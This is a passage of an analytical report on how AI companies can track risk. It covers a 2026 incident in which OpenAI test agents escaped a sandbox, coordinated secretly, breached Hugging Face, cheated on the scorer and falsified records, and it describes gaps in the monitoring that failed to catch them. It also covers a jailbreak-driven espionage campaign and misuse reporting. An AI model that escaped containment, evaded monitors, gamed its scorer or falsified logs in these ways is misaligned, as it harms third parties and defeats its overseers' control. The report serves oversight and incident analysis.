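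Limits on how many people can access the weights are open to challenge, since even RAND's experts could not agree on a number, but a company can still choose a defensible one in advance and explain it to its board.

### Who should see the readings

Publishing these numbers could help attackers. A thief who knew the outflow limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it, and one who knew the time to patch could estimate how long a newly disclosed flaw stays usable. Anthropic gave only a high-level description of its planned ASL-3 controls for this reason. The number of people with access is less revealing, although it gives a spy some idea of how many employees are worth approaching.

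The objection applies only to publishing the readings. A board committee or an outside auditor can see the exact readings under confidentiality, while the public learns only whether all limits held in the past quarter, who checked them and how often the escalation rule was triggered. Anthropic has part of this arrangement in place. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it must receive regular briefings. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has also called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

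Private reporting works only if the recipients act on it. OpenAI employees raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, according to people familiar with the matter, and some were left thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A committee told of a missed limit and a seven-day deadline has less room to delay than one that hears a general concern. Outsiders still could not tell whether the committee had acted, so the company should publish each escalation and its outcome once engineers have closed the gap and attackers can no longer use the information.

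## Containment incidents: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Containment keeps a model from reaching outside systems during training or testing. It is separate from weight security, which keeps thieves out of a developer's systems. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox (a sealed test environment) to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents that did the damage ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

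### From the first escape to the shutdown

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through an internal software service, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
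| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security tool raises another alert at 12:03. Staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |
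| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents escaped through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software, and broke into Hugging Face using leaked login credentials and flaws in its data processing. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the breach to the police by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

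OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack.

### What drove the agents

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

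The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. But they had worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check, so the simple cheat would have succeeded. An alarm for stolen answer keys would have matched OpenAI's explanation, but it could have missed much of what METR describes.

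Both reports attribute the agents' behavior to impossible tasks. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The number of unsolved tasks would be a leading indicator that is easy to track. People could check whether each of these tasks has a solution before the next run. OpenAI can't just delete them all, because a test without unsolved tasks could no longer measure improvement.

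OpenAI reviewed logs from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden routes increasingly often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. Both trends would have made good risk indicators, but OpenAI measured them only after the attack.

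METR's investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier escapes in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The number of messages is well supported because they had a copy of the board, but the explanation of motive depends more on interpretation.

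### The alarms before the attack

OpenAI's behaviour monitors were not running on these tests. These monitors are AI systems that check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters finding that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

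Ordinary security tools worked, at least in part. The agents took administrator control of the software service on the evening of 26 June, and an alert went off the next day. Staff investigated and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call team then advised that the run did not need to stop. A dashboard that showed only the time to detect a problem and the time until a person looked at it would have been green that day.

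OpenAI concedes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board, or of its significance, although responders had known about it for more than a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The sighting on 26 May came more than six weeks before the attack.

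A simple escalation rule could have changed this. For example, any successful connection from a sealed test to the internet could require staff to stop the run within an hour and tell the head of security the same day. This rule would have applied on 26 May. It would also add to staff's workload, since OpenAI runs many evaluations at once and, according to Reuters' sources, staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Applying the rule only to successful connections, not failed attempts, would mean fewer stoppages.

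There had been other near misses. Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on how to get around internal restrictions, apparently for future versions of itself, and that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. On 20 July OpenAI also disclosed that it had withdrawn from internal use an unreleased model, built to work for long periods, which had escaped its sandbox too.

*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own research. thezvi agrees that it was good news, but warns that a company that keeps patching each new symptom will eventually face a disaster. A monthly count of escapes would help show whether the patches are working. If the rate stays the same after each patch, the company has a general problem.

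### How long detection and shutdown took

OpenAI's chronology is detailed enough to calculate the readings that a containment dashboard would have shown for July.

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Share of the tests involved that behaviour monitors covered | 0% |
| Time from first outside contact (8 July) to the first alert | 11.5 days |
| Time from that alert until staff began to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
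| Time from that alert until staff shut down the last known copy of the model family | 10 days |
| Earlier warnings after which tests continued or resumed | 3 |

The second reading is too favorable to OpenAI, because the company's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert on 19 July went off because agents had moved on to attack OpenAI's own research systems.

The third reading does not show how much happened while staff investigated. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. At 17:34 one agent solved its assigned task, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests. The 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI set out in August would have stopped the tests at about 12:33, before the agents read the secrets.

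The fourth reading is long because a model can run in many places. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company can stop a model quickly only if it has a complete list of where the model is running.

Another indicator is the share of incidents that outsiders discover first, which is a harsh but useful measure of a company's monitoring and is hard to manipulate. Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. Outside researchers also found posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant wiki.

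### The October replay

In October OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune, which quotes OpenAI as saying it believes staff would have had time to step in. By the definitions used for alert levels, the warning time would have been over 30 hours, and the response time could have been under an hour.

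The result depends on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's August chronology, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, more than 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first leaked data to them at 04:38 on 11 July. A lead of slightly over 30 hours fits better with an escape late on 9 July, when an agent broke through the network controls by another route. If so, the alert would have come after the agents' first outside access. Dubach notes that Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to 02:28 on 9 July. The alert would still have come in time to prevent the breach, but the company should define "escape" before it compares detection times.

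OpenAI also tested its monitors on an incident it already knew. Its staff had spent months studying these logs and say that hindsight made them better at finding this kind of behaviour. The monitors could therefore be worse at catching the next attack than at catching the July one. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that no outside party has published a validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's account gives no detection rates.

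Replayed agents can't react to the monitor. In July some agents tried to falsify their own records because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI says the attempts it saw never changed the logs its monitors use. That is reassuring for this incident, but it doesn't show how agents would behave if they knew about the monitors and tried to evade them.

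In a more convincing test, outsiders would choose staged incidents that the monitors' builders have never seen and mix them with ordinary runs. OpenAI could then publish the share of incidents the monitors caught and the number of false alarms. It already uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts in its own tests, so the main change would be having outsiders choose the incidents.

### The September escape

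A real case from September is better evidence than the replay. During a training run, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. In July the first alert had taken eleven and a half days. The September case shows that the monitors can catch a new escape quickly, but we can't tell from one detection how many others they missed.

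The gap in speed also reflects where the two escapes took place. The September model was in training, which now has the strictest monitoring, while the July agents were in tests without behaviour monitors. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which now covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

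A monitoring system can review less traffic than it is supposed to. METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the version of the monitoring system that OpenAI used until 21 July. They found that it may have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have reviewed between May and July. The monitor also started its review only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR and Redwood did not test the newer system, but their findings are a good reason to calculate coverage from traffic logs rather than from the list of systems where the monitor is switched on.

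The new system offers one way to estimate what the monitors miss. Its first layer, a set of cheap classifiers that look at the model's internal activity, passes suspicious traffic on to stronger reviewers, together with a random 5% of the traffic that it considered harmless. If the reviewers find two real cases in that 5%, the classifiers have probably missed about 40 in total. If they find none, the company can be 95% confident only that the classifiers missed fewer than about 60. (Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every case that reaches them.)

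Because of false alarms, OpenAI currently pages staff at any hour only for alerts from frontier training, according to Diario TI. Other alerts go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The security alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did the first two days of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI treats evaluations like other traffic, staff might not see an alert about a Saturday escape until Monday. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would close this gap.

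### Three pauses

OpenAI paused training three times in the weeks after the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and using the research model and the models derived from it. In August it disclosed that it had paused Astra's training for two weeks, and that a larger run for a future model remained on hold. According to thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The third pause followed the September escape and lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

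The first pause followed an attack on another company, and the second came from a broader judgement about the models and the safeguards. The third was a direct response to a monitoring alert about one model's unauthorised internet access. Staff had noticed the same kind of event on 26 May and stopped nothing, so OpenAI had become much more cautious in four months. The number of pauses is therefore a poor indicator of danger, because it also rises when a company becomes less tolerant of risk. There is a separate dispute about whether such an alert should automatically trigger a pause.

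OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the same weeks, but the July failure was in the handling of a test, long before any release decision.

### Reporting misalignment

Developers had few rules for reporting an escape that did no measurable harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment, counted from when they become aware of the incident. The reports go to authorities, not to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki filled with agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

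After the wiki case, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how to share misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. OpenAI says it has since published a framework for investigating and disclosing these incidents, along with six initial reports. It also published findings on unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites.

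According to the August technical report, OpenAI was developing internal severity levels that would attach a response to each kind of behaviour, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. For training runs, OpenAI distinguished three responses: immediate containment, correction while training continues, and correction before the next run.

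The scale should depend on what an agent tried to do as well as on the damage. The events of 26 May harmed nobody, so a scale based on harm would have ranked them lowest, although agents had crossed a network boundary and shared the method. OpenAI's proposed levels are based on behaviour, which suits near misses better and would have ranked these events high. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme, used by aviation investigators, that sorts the causes of accidents into four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to supervision and the organisation. Under that scheme, the decision to let the run of 27 June continue would count as a failure of supervision, even though the agents committed the unsafe acts.

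METR thinks a full investigation, covering the training that produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts. A company could similarly report an escape within days and its cause later.

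### Counting near misses when detection improves

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents alongside those that did. Near misses are useful because there are more of them. But the number a company records depends on how many occur and on how many it notices:

recorded near misses = actual near misses × share detected.

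Suppose that ten escapes occur in one quarter and the company detects 20% of them. It records two. In the next quarter it halves the number of escapes to five and detects them all, so it records five. Its board would see the count rise two and a half times while the problem shrank by half. (These numbers are invented.)

Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because a developer with no reported incidents may have better containment or may not have searched its old logs. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar incidents, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April.

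The best correction is for a company to run its new monitor over last quarter's logs, so that it can compare both quarters with the same detector. OpenAI has already searched millions of past runs this way. The company has to keep its logs to do this, and it should divide the count by the number of runs, since it will probably see more escapes if it doubles its testing.

Developers with two independent detectors can also estimate how many escapes both missed, with the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. If behaviour monitors catch 30 escapes, network logs reveal 12, and nine appear in both, then the monitors caught nine of the 12 in the logs, or 75%. The 30 escapes are therefore probably about 75% of the total, which would be about 40. The two detectors found 33 between them, so about seven remain undiscovered. The true number of missed escapes is likely to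 be higher, because an escape that is hard to spot in one record is often hard to spot in the other.

Testing models on the same tasks removes the problem of unequal exposure, but the comparison can still mislead if one model's misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, and its monitors rely partly on that reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that became harder to see, rather than from less misbehaviour. Network logs would help to separate the two explanations, because they record outside connections regardless of what the model writes.

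## Misuse reports: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Before a model's release, testers estimate how often attackers could get past its safeguards. Misuse reports describe what customers did with the model after release, so they are lagging indicators. The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025, run by a group of hackers it calls GTG-1002.

### What Anthropic found

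Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. They told Claude they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the target's network, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target, such as approving a break-in or choosing which data to take.

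Anthropic says the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work but gives no formula for this share. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. As a rough check, Claude's share of the working time was between 86% and 99% in both, so Anthropic's figure is plausible. But time is a poor measure of importance, since the person's few minutes included the decision to attack.

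Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

### How long detection took, and what outsiders doubted

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its detection systems. It then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. The public learned of the campaign about eight weeks after its detection. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate the time from first abuse to detection, which is the most useful figure. It acknowledges that the attackers' cover story hid them long enough to launch the campaign.

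The main doubt concerns evidence. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation. Anthropic's report named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publication. The summary had claimed thousands of requests per second, but the correct figure was thousands in total, often several per second.

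Anthropic may have an interest in making its models look powerful, but it also had reasons to keep quiet about the GTG-1002 campaign, because the attackers had fooled Claude. Its description of Claude's mistakes also makes the account more credible. Outsiders can check more of the company's latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), than of the GTG-1002 account. The 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage group that used Claude and cites a Microsoft report on the same method of theft.

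### What changed inside Anthropic

After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also studied what had set GTG-1002 apart. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

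GTG-1002 received a risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts. An alarm based on the number of techniques would therefore have missed the group or flagged it along with minor cases. The group stood out for how it chained the techniques together and let Claude run them. Anthropic is now developing signals for this pattern, and its most capable models block some prohibited requests in real time.

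The public accounts describe changes to detection but not how staff escalated the case internally. Anthropic does not specify a level of misuse at which staff must tell executives or the board.

### The regular reports and their counts

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and again in September 2026. The latest covers eight months and seven kinds of harm, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical.

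OpenAI has published misuse reports since February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its June 2025 report had ten cases, while *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the following June, had only two. The later report covered a single theme, so the difference does not mean that misuse fell by 80%.

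Google's reports have a wider range of sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on cases of misuse of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Because Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies, Google can learn of attacks that would never appear in its own model logs. Developers without such a business have less information about attacks, especially those that use other companies' models.

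Even a complete count can be misleading. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explained in an earlier edition that several reports may concern the same user or image, and that follow-up reports also count. The number of offenders could therefore be much lower.

### Why reports can rise while misuse falls

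Misuse counts have the same flaw as near-miss counts because they also depend on the share of cases the company detects. Suppose a company reports 100 cases in one quarter and 150 in the next, while its detection rate improves from 20% to 40%. The true number of cases fell from 500 (100 ÷ 0.20) to 375 (150 ÷ 0.40). A board that judged the company by its reports would penalize it for better monitoring, and a company could make its numbers look better by monitoring less.

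Measuring severity instead does not fully solve this problem. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Even if the true share stayed at one third, the share among banned accounts would reach 56% if Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching these accounts relative to lower-risk ones. This is plausible because the second half began at about the time Anthropic found GTG-1002 and then expanded its detection. However, Guru and colleagues also found that users increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already broken into, which suggests that some of the rise is real.

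Running a new detector over old logs is harder for misuse than for escapes from a test environment, because misuse logs contain customers' conversations. Keeping them beyond Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 would make it easier to compare quarters but would reduce customers' privacy.

### Better measures

Five other measures tell a board more than the number of cases.

| Measure | What a public case shows | Main weakness |
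|---|---|---|
| Time from first abuse to detection | Anthropic gave no start date for GTG-1002 | Cases nobody detects have no time, so the average looks too good |
| Share of cases that outsiders found first | Anthropic found GTG-1002 itself | Outsiders may never learn which model an attacker used |
| Severity | GTG-1002 scored 100 out of 100 | The company grades its own cases |
| Share of banned users who return | The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account | Counts only those whom the company recognises |
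| Share of planted test cases detected | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure in its threat reports | Covers only the kinds of misuse that testers imagine |

AI companies need to detect misuse quickly to prevent much harm. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. In one break-in, attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker also used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A company that needs a week to notice such an attacker will be too late to stop the first theft but could prevent several later ones.

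Planted cases are the only measure in the table that estimates the detection rate directly. To imitate GTG-1002, testers could open ordinary accounts, pose as a security company and attack a simulated network in small steps. The monitoring staff must not know which accounts are fake. The test also needs many planted cases. If the company plants 50 and catches 20, its best estimate of the detection rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 27% to 54%. The 150 reports in the example would then correspond to 280 to 550 true cases, and the company could not tell whether misuse had fallen from 500. With 400 planted cases in each quarter, the ranges would hardly overlap, at about 410 to 610 true cases for the first quarter and 330 to 425 for the second.

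### When should a company tell the police?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before apparently killing herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

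OpenAI had considered telling police earlier. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated a referral after the suspect's chats about gun violence over several days. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI's rule for referrals required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided the account did not meet it.

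O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described a more flexible rule in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, contains much the same rule.

| | June 2025 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that triggers a referral | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
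| Evidence | Credible and imminent planning | The user need not mention a target, means or time |
| Who judges | Human reviewers | Human reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
| Result for this account | Ban | Ban and referral |

The risk that triggers a referral is nearly the same as before, but reviewers now need less evidence of it. A board that read only the wording of the limit could miss this change.

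O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have found the account by applying the new criteria to old bans. A company that widens its referral rule should recheck at least the past year's violence-related bans. It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026) notes that police had already had contact with the attacker over mental health.

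The ban also failed. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim that ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

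### The privacy objection

OpenAI defended a strict rule by arguing that too many referrals also do harm. Police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and the family, and people expect some privacy when they write to a chatbot. Many users also discuss violence because they are afraid, writing fiction or following the news.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and that ten of the users would go on to attack somebody. A strict rule refers three of the ten to the police, along with 0.5% of the others, or about 50 people. A looser rule refers eight of the ten and 5% of the others, or about 500 people. The looser rule catches five more attackers but sends the police to about 450 more people who would never have attacked anyone. Many people would accept 90 needless visits for each additional attacker caught if the visits were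 quiet conversations, but fewer would if they were armed raids.

An intermediate step could make the choice less stark. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI will be able to notify parents when it suspends a teenager's account for violence. For adults, a company could treat disagreement among reviewers over a referral as an alert level. An outside specialist in violent threats would then have to examine the case within 24 hours and record the reasons for the decision. The June 2025 debate would have triggered this rule.

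OpenAI now publishes one figure on law enforcement referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's claim that it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. The number depends on how many users are dangerous, how many of them OpenAI detects and how much evidence its referral rule requires, so it could rise because the company loosened its rule, even if users were no more dangerous.

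OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and a new one every six months. The most useful figures to add would be the number of cases reviewers considered but did not refer, the time from flag to referral, and the share of referrals in which police found a real threat. OpenAI would need police to report back for the last figure, and the direct contacts it has promised Canadian law enforcement could help with that.

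## Staff concerns: the 2026 open letter and internal reporting channels

Employees often know about a problem before executives do. At OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response learned of a message board built by agents more than a week after the incident responders did. A board of directors that hears staff concerns early has a leading indicator. In 2026, however, outsiders mostly learned what staff thought from an open letter, resignations and the press.

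### What staff said in public

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to pause. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 for 2 August.

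GitHub user akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These counts don't reliably measure alarm about one's own employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Signing was therefore probably easier at Anthropic than at a company whose leaders disliked the idea. Even so, 267 of the signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

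A signature is also weak evidence of what worries the signer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that the signers published with their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers' companies "could just stop".

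Staff who resign over their concerns give up more than those who only sign a letter. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he left two months before his company shares were due to vest. The article also lists the departure of Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team and resigned in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

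A count of departures from safety teams would have included Sharma but not Coxon. Coxon worked on training new models, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger then clarified that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about the superintelligence that later models might produce. A board that asked staff only whether AI worried them would therefore learn very little about the risk from an upcoming release.

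The most specific report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came in November and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees at the two companies reportedly no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost.

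Two dozen unnamed sources cannot show how common these doubts were at either company. The boards could have found out months earlier through an anonymous survey about a particular model, with separate questions on its release and its internal use.

### The formal channels

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious concerns (text in Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It may withhold a report from an officer or director only if the report accuses that person of wrongdoing.

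OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days, much less than a quarter, after its August warning about the model. Under the law, a concern that an employee raised in that time might not have reached the directors until after the release.

The route is also open only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe in good faith either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet on 26 May would have struggled to claim a danger of that size. The better argument would have been that OpenAI was not following its own published safety framework, which the law also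 forbids.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a review by a legal research institute, welcomes the reports to directors but finds several gaps:

- The law does not clearly define which employees are covered. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, a narrow one only part of the safety team.
- An employee may use the anonymous route in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe the claim. Someone who meets only the lower standard and loses their anonymity may have no claim under this section.
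- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large. Employees can also sue, and once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.
- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection.

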